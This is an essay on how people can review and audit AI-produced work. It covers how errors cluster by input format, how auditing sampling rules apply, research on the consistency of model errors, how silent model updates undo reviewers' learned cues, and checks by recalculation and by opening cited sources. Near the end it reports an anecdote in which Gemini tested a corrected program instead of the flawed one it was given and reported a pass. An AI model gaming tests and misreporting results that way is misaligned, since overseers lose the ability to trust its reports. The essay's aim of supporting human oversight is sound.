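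Errors can cluster by format even when individual answers are unstable. On the health records, the OpenAI tool gave the same answer in all three runs for only 14% of CSV records, compared with more than 95% of records in the other three formats. So a reviewer who asked the tool again about a CSV record would often get a different answer. She would know that most of the errors were in CSV records, but she couldn't predict which of those records would go wrong.

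Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question in several slightly different ways and combining the answers. Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler version, taking the majority answer from three identical runs. This reduced the share of items whose answer depended on the format by only about 7 percentage points, from an average of 44%. Repeating a question helps when the errors are random, but much less when the input itself causes them.

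The study tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are old models, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller ones, so newer tools may handle CSV files much better. Two experts confirmed that the four versions of an item had the same content, but they checked only 20 items. The study also shows that errors cluster by format, while Schneier and Sanders wrote about clustering by topic. But clustering by format still matters to a reviewer, because format is a feature she can see.

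Earlier evidence also suggests that errors cluster, but by other features. GPTZero's scan of 4,841 NeurIPS papers found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers. If the references had been scattered at random, they would have appeared in about 99 papers. A reviewer who finds one fabricated reference in a paper should therefore check the others. People cause at least part of this clustering, since only some authors would have let a model write their references and failed to check them.

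In the DELEGATE-52 editing tests, a few severe failures caused most of the damage, so it was concentrated in certain documents. Errors may also cluster by the wording of the input, since GPT-5.2 got the physics question wrong in nearly every attempt.

Errors can also spread within a single piece of work. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns of "amplification risk", where a small error in one part of an AI system grows as later parts process it. An agent that misreads an exchange rate at the start of a task will get every converted amount wrong. One wrong amount is then a strong reason to check the others, as it would be if a clerk had copied the wrong rate.

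This evidence makes a purely random scatter of errors unlikely, though none of it measures how errors are distributed in an ordinary batch of AI office work. AI errors probably cluster by the format, wording or source of the input more than by day or by which employee's name is on the work, because a model doesn't get tired.

### Following the right feature

If AI errors cluster by input, a reviewer who finds one needs to expand her search to similar inputs. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 invoices arrived in an unusual format, two in each batch of 50, and that the AI system got exactly one of each pair wrong, making 20 errors as before.

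If the reviewer checks five invoices per batch and reads the rest of any batch with an error, she will find two errors and read 190 invoices on average. This is even worse than with random scatter, because each batch has only one error, so reading the rest of the batch finds no more. If she instead responds to the first error by reading every invoice in the same format, she will find between 17 and 18 errors and read about 131 invoices on average.

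She is unlikely to guess the relevant feature from one error. Even if she needs to see two errors before she notices that they share a format, her sample will contain about 12 on average. But she can't notice the format unless the office keeps the original files, because in a finished ledger an entry from a CSV file looks the same as one from a PDF.

Some features in the auditing standard are still useful for AI work. "Type of transaction" may coincide with a type of input, for example if one supplier sends all its invoices as spreadsheets. But features such as location and period describe where and when people did the work. For AI work, an auditor would do better to record which system and prompt produced each item, and from what kind of file.

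Auditors can also use such features before they find any errors. Auditing standards allow them to divide a population into groups of similar items and sample each group separately. Auditors usually group items by value or, for unpaid bills, by age, but for AI work they could group them by input format. Under the AUASB's rules, results from one group apply only to that group, so 59 clean Markdown records are no evidence about CSV records. To be confident that fewer than 5% of the items in each group are wrong, the auditor needs 59 clean items from each.

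### Testing a tool instead of its output

Auditors already have a method for software whose errors depend entirely on the input. Many companies use automated controls, such as a program that rejects an invoice with no matching order. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, an auditor who has tested such a control may conclude the next year that it still works, without repeating the test, after confirming that it has not changed. The PCAOB calls this benchmarking and allows it because fully automated controls don't generally break down through human failure.

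The PCAOB also describes how such a control can fail. A company designs a control on the assumption that a file will contain only positive amounts. When customers' credits, which are negative, start to appear, the control stops working for that file, although nobody has changed the program. An auditor could have found the problem by testing a single credit, but not by testing more positive amounts. For ordinary software, an auditor should therefore test many kinds of item, and may need only one of each kind.

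A language model is partly like a conventional program and partly like a clerk. Its errors can depend on the kind of input, so an auditor has to test many kinds. But it can answer the same question differently on different runs, as the OpenAI tool did with CSV records, so the auditor also needs many items of each kind. Benchmarking requires a stable program too, but the company behind a model may change it at any time.

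In March 2026 the FRC issued what it calls the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). The guidance covers tools that auditors use, not those their clients use to prepare accounts, but the testing problem is the same. The FRC suggests that firms certify each tool for a particular use by testing it on typical cases, unusual cases and a diverse range of others, because it is hard to predict where such tools will do badly.

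The FRC leaves it to professional judgment how many cases to test and how much output a person should review. It suggests that auditors may review a tool's output less extensively if the tool consistently did well in testing and staff know how to use it. It may be appropriate for auditors to review more when they write their own prompts, because the firm's tests did not cover those prompts.

This is a kind of switching rule, and the format study helps show when it is sound. Good results on 299 random items of one kind justify lighter review of the tool's work on that kind. If the firm tested only text files, an auditor who uploads a spreadsheet has no test results to rely on. The FRC's condition about prompts should therefore apply to file types too.

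### Errors that a sample of the output cannot find

The FRC lists omission as one of five kinds of output error for language models. Sampling a finished document will not reveal an omission, however large or random the sample is. If an AI system correctly enters 950 of a client's 1,000 invoices in the ledger and skips the rest, an auditor who checks a random 59 entries, or all 950, will find nothing wrong.

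The PCAOB addressed the human version of this problem long before language models. An auditor who suspects that a client has left out purchases should sample from a source that would include the missing items, such as later payments, rather than from the recorded debts to suppliers, and check that each item appears in the records. Similarly, a reviewer of AI work can sample the documents the system received and look for each one in the output. In the example, a random sample of 59 of the 1,000 original invoices would include at least one of the 50 missing ones about 95% of the time.

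A reviewer may be tempted to dismiss a bizarre error as a fluke. Auditing standards allow an auditor to leave an error out of the projection if it is an anomaly, meaning that it clearly doesn't represent the rest. But the AUASB expects this only in "extremely rare circumstances" and requires the auditor to do extra work until she is highly certain that the error does not affect the other items.

That is a good rule for AI errors, because how strange an AI error looks is a poor guide to how common it is. If a random sample of 100 from 1,000 invoices includes one where the system entered a telephone number as the amount due, the best estimate is that about ten of the 1,000 have a similar error. The reviewer could look for what these errors have in common, for example by checking the other invoices with the same layout.

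Some firms may hope to avoid sampling by having an AI tool check every item. The FRC notes that such tools can cover a whole population, but that the result for each item may be less conclusive than an auditor's own test. Suppose a tool checks all 1,000 invoices and misses the errors on one supplier's forms because it misreads their layout. Checking every invoice avoids the risk of an unlucky sample, but a person who reviews only the invoices the tool flagged will not see that supplier's errors. If she also reads a random sample of the invoices the tool passed, she may find one of the errors and trace it to the layout.

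## Whether AI errors have regularities a reviewer could learn

An auditor who traces an AI's invoice error to an unusual layout has a cue she can use on the next batch. With enough cues like that, she could develop instincts for AI work as good as those she has for bookkeepers' work. The argument against reviewers' instincts depends on the assumption that she can't, because AI work doesn't meet Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition, valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them.

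A tool does not have to be consistent to have valid cues, as the one that misread CSV records showed.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building software that extracts information from text, defines systematic errors as those that share a cause, such as a term missing from a program's dictionary. Random errors, such as novel misspellings and very ambiguous phrases, have no common cause. The guide advises developers who use language models to test whether errors vary with the wording of the prompt, the length of the input or the type of concept.

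Researchers can also look for regularity within a single item by having a system do it many times. They split the error into bias, which is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the results differ between runs:

> error = bias² + variance

Suppose an AI tool enters the same invoice ten times and gets it right four times, scoring 1 for each right entry and 0 for each wrong one. Its average score of 0.4 is 0.6 short of perfect, so bias² is 0.36. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Their sum, 0.6, is the tool's error rate on that invoice, and variance accounts for 40% of it. For work that is simply right or wrong, variance's share of the error is the chance that the tool would get an item right on a second attempt if a reviewer picked one of its errors at random and had it redo that item.

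The table compares three invented tools that each get 10 of 100 invoices wrong on average.

| Tool | Which invoices go wrong | Variance as a share of error | Errors caught by reading the 20 handwritten invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The same 10 in every run, with nothing visible in common | 0% | 2 of 10 |
| B | Any of the 100, each with a 10% chance | 90% | 2 of 10 |
| C | Any of the 20 handwritten ones, each with a 50% chance | 50% | 10 of 10 |

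A reviewer can use the share of errors that vary between runs to judge whether doing an item again would help, but not whether the errors have a cue she could learn. Tool A gives the same answers every time, but she can't learn where it will fail on new invoices. Tool C's answers change from run to run, yet she can find all its errors by reading a fifth of the batch.

### The Hot Mess of AI

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, they measured the share of real models' error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence. It is 0 if a model's errors are the same in every run and 1 if they are entirely inconsistent.

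The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included GPQA (hard science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported software problems. Each model did each item at least 30 times. On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers also varied the sample questions placed before the real one, so some of the variation in answers came from the input.

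Errors became more erratic as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Questions that need long reasoning are usually harder, and accuracy was lower on them. To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split the runs of each question at their median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were more consistent between runs than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent, although this trend was noisy. So when a large model gets an easy question wrong, a reviewer who asks again may often get the same error, as with GPT-5.2's wrong answer to the mistranslated physics question.

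When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, the variance, or erratic part of the error, fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. An average of 32 answers therefore has about a thirty-second of the variance of one answer. The unchanged bias may be why taking the majority of three runs did so little for the tools that misread CSV files.

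### Objections to the measure

*Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, accuses the researchers of emphasising the results that fit their claim about model size. He writes that in most of the experiments on size, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. He also objects to the word "incoherence", because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent even though it would hardly ever make a mistake.

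One co-author accepted in the comments that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. Another, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He called the effect of model size complex and the effect of task length extremely robust.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the result on length. For many questions, a short line of reasoning can plausibly support only one or two of the answer choices, while a longer one could support more. The questions themselves would then make answers vary more in longer runs, whichever model answered them.

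That objection is important for forecasting how advanced AI will behave, but it matters much less to a reviewer. If longer reasoning tends to come with more errors, she can use length as a warning sign regardless of whether the question or the model is responsible. An agent's log is often too long to read, but she may be able to choose which tasks to check from its length alone. GPQA's human difficulty labels were a poor guide to how long models would reason, but different models tended to reason longer on the same questions. She could therefore learn something from a log that she could not get from her own sense of what is hard.

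The cue helps a reviewer choose between tasks, but not between two attempts at the same task, because longer and shorter runs were about equally accurate. It also failed for one model, o3-mini, which did better on coding tasks where it took more actions.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, argues that errors that look erratic may have recognisable causes. The author mainly suspects that models stop using information they read early in a long task. He reports seeing this often when Claude writes code, and predicts that repeating the relevant requirement just before the decision would fix most such errors, though he has not tested this. If he is right, reviewers could learn a simple rule, which is to start by checking a long piece of AI work against the earliest instructions.

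### Predicting errors from the task

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that AI errors have cues. It introduces 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, or attention. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for the highest.

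The researchers illustrate the idea with a system whose levels in four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2. It will probably fail a question that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question needs twice as much of the second ability as the system has. The failure would look strange to someone who thought the system had one overall level of ability, especially if she had just seen it use its strong third ability on something much harder.

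Two of the scales measure things a reviewer could easily notice. One is how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised the common ones. The other is volume. A model that gets each sum right 99% of the time will get all ten sums in a set right only about 90% of the time, even though the set needs no more mathematical ability than a single sum.

Zhou and Pacchiardi's team then trained a simple program to predict whether each of 15 models would get a question right, using these ratings and one for how hard the answer is to guess. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The program averaged 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks, with the averages weighted toward the more accurate models.

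Suppose a model gets 16% of items wrong, and the program's risk ratings for right and wrong items follow bell curves of equal width. By a rough calculation, a reviewer who reads the 20% of items rated riskiest would catch about 60% of the errors if the program scores 0.84, and just under half if it scores 0.75. Reading a random 20% of items would catch about 20% of the errors.

A program can therefore find regularities in AI errors. The researchers report that using only six of the scales gave comparable predictions, so the pattern may be simple enough for a person to learn. However, they did not test whether people can make these predictions. The most accurate model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models. On new benchmarks, the program's accuracy also fell most for reasoning models, which are the most similar to current ones. The researchers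 attribute this mainly to gaps in their data, including a shortage of very hard questions.

The obscurity of a claim may help a reviewer spot fabrication. Kalai and colleagues' account of why models invent facts suggests that they should do so more when a fact is obscure, and GPT-4o did make more errors on quiz questions whose answers had no Wikipedia entry. A reviewer who knows her field can often judge how obscure a claim is. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* describes a model's invented items as independent of what the source text contains, so the source itself may offer no warning.

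A reviewer can miss fewer errors with a tool that errs often but in a regular pattern than with one that errs rarely but at random. Suppose one tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 items, all within 100 items of a kind she recognises, while another makes 20 errors scattered at random. If she has time to read 100 items and catches every error she reads, she will miss none of the first tool's errors and about 18 of the second's. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that accuracy scores cannot distinguish tools that fail predictably from tools that don't, and that aviation and nuclear engineers prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

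One study tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. Its measures included whether an agent got the same result each time and whether its stated confidence matched its success. Recent gains in ability brought only small improvements in reliability. The study's measure of predictability is based on the agent's own confidence, so it doesn't show whether a person could predict the failures. But the results suggest that the stated confidence of better models doesn't give reviewers much better warning of likely errors.

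### How fast reviewers find out

A reviewer can use a valid cue only if she has had a chance to learn it, and the practice needed varies greatly with the task. Kahneman and Klein point out that a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples, while a chess master needs about 10,000 hours. A reviewer could learn quickly that a tool misreads handwriting, but she would need much longer to learn a pattern that involves several weak cues.

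Feedback also differs widely between fields.

| Work | What exposes an error | How soon | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program that checks every step | Usually minutes or less | A theorem that is valid but does not mean what its author intended |
| Code with tests | A failing test | Usually minutes | Bugs that the tests do not cover, which can last for years |
| Legal citations | Looking up the decision | Minutes, if anyone looks | Real decisions that the brief misdescribes, unless someone reads them |
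| Contract drafting | A dispute | Years | Bad clauses that nobody ever disputes |
| Business strategy | The company's results | Years | Most errors, because nobody sees how another strategy would have done |

When a recommendation fails, a strategist can't tell whether it was bad or just unlucky. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback that professionals get on their long-term judgments as delayed, sparse and ambiguous, and a consultant who accepts an AI system's market forecast gets the same kind of feedback. Experience with AI work in that field will probably make her more confident but no better at reviewing it.

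Reviewers get the best feedback where they need instinct least. If a program checks every step of a proof, nobody has to guess which step is wrong. A programmer can still apply what she learns from failing tests when she reviews code without tests. But many agents run the tests and fix the failures before handing over the code, so she sees only the errors the tests missed, and she gets slow feedback or none on those.

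A reviewer learns nothing useful from an error she misses, and she may learn something false. If she catches a third of a tool's errors, she accepts twenty as correct for every ten she catches, and she will come to see whatever those twenty have in common as safe.

A reviewer also learns an accurate tool's error patterns more slowly, because she sees fewer errors. Suppose she reviews 50 items a day and catches a third of the errors. If the tool is wrong once in 20 items, she will notice ten errors in about 12 working days. If it is wrong once in 200, noticing ten will take about 120 working days, and ten is still few errors from which to find a pattern.

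A reviewer could learn the tool's error patterns faster by giving it work whose answers she already knows. A lawyer, for example, could ask it questions from matters she has already researched thoroughly and check its answers the same afternoon. She would then practice on real errors and get quick feedback, which is normally scarce in her field. The cues she learned might not carry over to new questions if the old matters are much simpler or more famous than her current ones.

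### What people learn from exposure

People learn about AI systems when they see the results. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants and Kelly and colleagues' trivia players each did so within a single experiment.

People seem to learn less from experience without such results, and in He, Shorrer and Xia's experiment it gave them no advantage in predicting an AI's choices. The tasks and the people were different, so the contrast is only suggestive.

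Plenty of practice may not produce good judgment, even when results are available. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed. According to the Michael Lewis book they cite, scouts often overlooked important information and gave too much weight to how a player looked. Similarly, a reviewer could read AI drafts for years and still put too much trust in the tidy ones.

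The most impressive example of learning from exposure is the group of five experienced ChatGPT users who identified AI-written articles very accurately, evidently because they had learned real cues. But recognising AI writing is easier to learn than finding AI errors, because the feedback is better. Anyone can ask a chatbot for an article and be certain that a machine wrote it, but they have to check the facts to know whether the article is right.

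The habits of style that reveal a machine author are likely to appear in correct and incorrect sentences alike, so they would have a likelihood ratio of about 1 as a guide to which sentence is wrong.

Suppose a file has 100 pages written by people, 5 of them wrong, and 100 written by an AI system, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer who can identify every AI page could use AI authorship as a cue to error. That cue appears on 10 of the 15 wrong pages and 90 of the 185 correct ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. It doesn't help her tell which AI pages are wrong. If the AI system were as accurate as the people, the ratio would be 1.

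Recognising machine-written text still helps a reviewer decide which rules to apply. If a passage in a colleague's report seems to be a machine's, the reviewer can trust its tidiness less and look instead for obscure claims, awkward file formats and missing citations.

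## How model updates undo what reviewers learn

A reviewer who finds that her tool misreads spreadsheets has learned about one version of one product. Kahneman and Klein's second condition, an adequate opportunity to learn, depends on how long that version stays in use and how much of her knowledge still applies to the next one.

### What can change

The most obvious change is a new model, but *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists many others. A provider can retrain a model slightly or compress it to run more cheaply. It can also rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's request), adjust the filters that block some answers, connect a different search tool, or send some requests to another model. The reviewer may see the same product name throughout, which would put her in the position of Hogarth's personnel manager, whose applicants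 changed without his knowledge.

Abraham and Bucknall checked the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight publish release notes, but fewer than half document changes in how an existing model behaves. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses exactly which version is answering.

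These findings concern disclosure, so they don't show how often models change silently. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) comes closer to measuring that. The study sent hourly requests to 189 APIs, the connections through which software uses a model, for more than four months. It compared the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words and found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the APIs. Two hosting companies declined to give details when asked about the changes. Some of the changes may have been too small for a reviewer to notice.

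The best-known evidence comes from *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several months apart. It found substantial changes in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour, according to the summary in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026). Critics argued that part of the apparent decline reflected changed behaviour rather than lost ability. For example, the later GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers' test counted that code as broken. But such a change can also mislead a reviewer who uses layout as one of her cues.

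### How long a version lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days, a record according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026).

Few offices change models that often. Epoch AI counts even a small gain as a new lead, and the lead passes between companies, while an office may stay with one supplier. Retirement dates show how long an office could keep a model.

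| Model and where people used it | Released | Retirement date | Available for about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 through Anthropic's API | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's API | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 through OpenAI's API | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |

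A programmer who built a tool on GPT-5 could therefore keep using the model for almost three times as long as a lawyer who used it in ChatGPT. OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires its main models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models. It had withdrawn GPT-4o once before, then restored it, partly because some paying users said they needed more time to move their work.

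### Seven errors to learn from

Suppose a reviewer checks 20 items a day, 2% of them contain a serious error, and her office changes models every seven weeks, or 35 working days. Between changes, she will review 700 items, 14 of them with serious errors. If she notices half of those errors, she has seven to learn from, and they may be of several types, such as three invented sources, two wrong totals, a misread date and an omission.

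Whether seven errors are enough to learn the cue depends on how strong it is. If CSV files made up a tenth of the records handled by the OpenAI tool that misread them, they would account for about 70% of its errors. Nearly nine times in ten, a reviewer who noticed seven of the tool's errors would find at least four in CSV files, so she could easily learn the cue.

She would struggle to spot a weaker cue. Suppose a fifth of the items contain tables, and half of the errors are in those items, for a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. There is only a 50% chance that at least four of her seven errors involve tables. A feature that is equally common but unrelated to errors would appear in four or more of the seven about 3% of the time. If she considers ten such features, there is a 29% chance that at least one will look like a cue.

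If she kept the same model for a year, or about 250 working days, she would notice about 50 errors. If she believed in the pattern only when at least 17 of them involved tables, she would detect the real cue almost every time, and an unrelated feature would fool her only about 1% of the time. A careful reviewer with a year on one model can learn cues that she would often miss in seven weeks.

### When a better model does worse

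A more accurate model gives a reviewer fewer errors to learn from, and those errors may occur in cases where she has learned to trust the system. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. After a year, she knows she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

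The researchers tested this idea in a game with online workers. An AI called Marvin labelled each box as defective or not. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, or they could spend time to get the right answer and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a rule that workers could learn, such as failing on blue squares.

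After 75 of the 150 boxes, some workers got a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the new version made no new kinds of error, so it might now fail only on small blue squares. For another group, it failed on boxes that the old version had labelled correctly. Because this second group had to learn a new pattern of errors, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had not improved.

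The payments show why. The table gives earnings per 100 boxes in the simplest cases, calculated from the game's rules.

| Situation | Boxes accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Marvin, worker knows where it fails | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New Marvin, all errors in the familiar area, worker keeps the old rule | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New Marvin, all errors outside the familiar area, worker keeps the old rule | 80 | 15 | $0.20 |
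| New Marvin, worker accepts everything | 100 | 15 | $1.00 |
| New Marvin, worker has learned the new pattern | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

When all the errors move, a worker who follows the old rule earns less than one who accepts every label, because she spends her effort on the 20 boxes that no longer contain any errors and accepts all 15 errors.

The workers were not experts, and the game told them after each box whether they had been right, so they could recover within the game. A lawyer with slow feedback might follow an outdated rule for months. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that the problem is worst for users who already know a system well and feel confident about it. If so, updates would harm experienced reviewers most.

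Reviewers also tend to trust an improved model more in general. A reviewer who assumes that AI finds the same things difficult as people do may see a new version solve something its predecessor couldn't, and then check the routine pages less carefully too.

An update may still be worth having even if it destroys a reviewer's cues. Suppose she reviews 1,000 items. The old model makes 20 errors and she catches 12, so 8 get through. If the new model makes 8 errors and she catches only 2 without her cues, 6 get through and the office is better off. But if the new model makes 12 errors and she catches 3, 9 get through and the office is worse off, even though the new model is more accurate.

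### How many of the errors are new

Recent studies have measured how often an update breaks something that used to work. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged how relevant documents were to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had judged correctly. A different prompt produced much higher rates of these new errors for nearly all the model families tested.

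Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flips" for problems that an old model version gets right and its update gets wrong. They compared old and new versions of small open models on six benchmarks. Every update improved average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points. However, on one programming test, the new versions failed at least 8% of the problems that the old ones had solved. In another case, an old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor named the howler monkey.

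Sheng and Lu also asked whether the flips were the questions on which the old model had been least confident. They often were on multiple-choice questions, but on programming problems the old model's confidence predicted flips poorly, sometimes no better than chance. None of the other signals they tried worked for every task and update. The models were much smaller than the ones most professionals use, but nothing in the results suggests that a reviewer could have guessed where the new failures would be.

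A small flip rate can account for most of a good model's errors. Suppose the old version gets 90 of 100 items right and the new one gets 94. If 5% of the old version's correct answers flip to wrong, that makes 4.5 new errors on average. Three-quarters of the 6 errors the reviewer now has to catch are then on items the old version got right.

Fewer than three-quarters of her cues may have failed, because a new version can make errors on different items of the same kind. Suppose a tool misreads half of the 20 handwritten invoices in a batch, at random, and a new version misreads 30% of them. On average, three of the new version's six errors will be on invoices that the old one read correctly, but all six will still be on handwritten invoices. Both studies counted flips on individual items, and neither checked whether the errors had moved to a different kind of item, so their figures probably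 overstate how much a reviewer has to relearn.

### Cues that expire

Some cues expire. In 2022 and 2023, people learned to recognise AI-generated images by counting fingers, because image generators often drew malformed hands. Newer generators draw hands much better. A sixth finger is still good evidence that an image is artificial, so the rule seldom gives a false alarm. Someone who relies on it may therefore see more images pass without noticing that the rule has stopped working.

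Reviewers who learned in 2024 to compare word counts would have caught much of the damage GPT-4o did in Laban and colleagues' editing tests, but little of the damage Claude Opus 4.6 did.

Complaints from people who run open models themselves show a similar shift. According to *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), crashes made up 60% of the reported problems with Alibaba's original Qwen model. Reports of wrong behaviour rose from 21% of the total for that model to 40% for Qwen2.5. The shift matters because wrong answers are harder to notice than crashes, but these are shares of complaints, many of which concern the surrounding software, so they don't show that wrong answers became more common.

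### What survives an update

Other cues have lasted through several generations of models. In van Noord and Voors's Dutch puzzles, four models from two companies, released years apart, all did worst on the puzzles that people found hardest. Models also still invent sources, though less often, so checking that obscure sources exist will probably remain useful after the next update.

Some reviewers may also drop old habits when they know that the model has changed. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined 246 people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their requests had settled into a routine with the old model, but with the new one they became about as varied as a beginner's. However, these people chose to switch, and the study looked at how they worded requests, which may be a poor guide to how they checked answers. After a silent update, users would have no reason to start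 afresh.

An office can avoid many surprises by requesting a dated version of a model instead of the newest one. All nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied offer versioned names through their APIs, but only five document a name that customers can use to stay on the same version. Staff who use a chatbot usually can't choose a dated version. A fixed name doesn't guarantee that the filters and other software around the model stay the same, and none of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to verify that they do.

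Customers can look for some of those changes themselves. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap method that uses prompts for which a model finds two or more next words almost equally likely. A small change to the model can shift those odds, so a different mix of answers suggests that the model has changed. An office can use the test to learn when to be careful, but not which cues to stop using.

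Developers could also make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues trained models with an added penalty for errors on cases the previous version got right. In three prediction tasks, including credit risk, this removed some of the new errors with little loss of accuracy, but removing most of them reduced accuracy more. They used simple classifiers, and the method may be harder to apply to language models.

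Companies could use release notes to warn reviewers about known failures, but only two of the nine use them to flag safety-relevant changes to existing models. Even a thorough note would cover the average customer's work and might miss the one type of contract a particular firm handles.

The firm can learn more by testing the new version on its own past work. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both models and compare the results before they switch. If the reviewer in the earlier example had 700 old items with verified answers and the new model also got 2% wrong, she would see all 14 errors at once instead of noticing seven over seven weeks. She could also compare them with the old version's errors on the same items to see which of her cues still worked.

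## Checks that do not depend on guessing where the error is

A reviewer whose cues stop working after an update can still use checks that catch an error wherever it is. She can check a random sample to estimate how often a tool is wrong, but that leaves most of the errors in place. To find them, she has to compare each item with something else, such as the cited document, a fresh calculation or the answer from another model.

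### Opening every source

Looking up each citation takes no instinct, and it is how judges and clerks caught most of the invented cases. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how much opening the sources helps. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran twelve AI reviewing systems on them. About a quarter of the errors misrepresented a cited paper, for example by reversing its conclusion.

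Skepthical, a system the researchers built, always retrieves the papers cited for the claims it checks. In astrophysics it caught 47% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. Anthropic's agent Claude Code could also download papers, but it never did. In machine learning, Skepthical had no advantage, probably because the models already knew that literature well. An expert should likewise gain most from opening the sources she doesn't know.

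Skepthical still missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics, mainly because it never selected the affected claims for checking. A reviewer who opens only the sources that seem important has the same problem, because she is guessing where the errors are.

### Recalculating and testing

In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, given long instructions, caught 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading them. With the same instructions in Claude Code, where it could write and run short programs, it caught 91%, and its catch rate for mathematical errors rose from 55% to 71%. But when Claude Code received only a one-sentence request for a referee report, it wrote no programs and caught 42% of the numerical errors, so someone has to ask for the calculations.

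Recalculation catches slips more reliably than it catches what James Reason calls mistakes. If an AI system pays salespeople 8% commission when their contract says 5%, a reviewer who multiplies each person's sales by 8% will confirm every figure. To find the error, she has to check the rate against the contract.

Programmers run tests, which compare a program's results with the expected ones. But an agent can pass its tests without delivering the requested software. A model can also change the program it is supposed to test. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking an early version of Google's Gemini to test a deliberately flawed sorting program. Gemini wrote a corrected version, tested that instead, and reported a pass. This is one anecdote about an old model, but a reviewer can easily guard against the problem by running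 the tests herself on the original file.

### What a formal proof guarantees

Mathematicians have the strictest check. They write a proof as code in a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Terence Tao worries that AI proofs look convincing whether or not they are right. He said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that forcing AI to write in a language like Lean "in principle, solves most of the problem".

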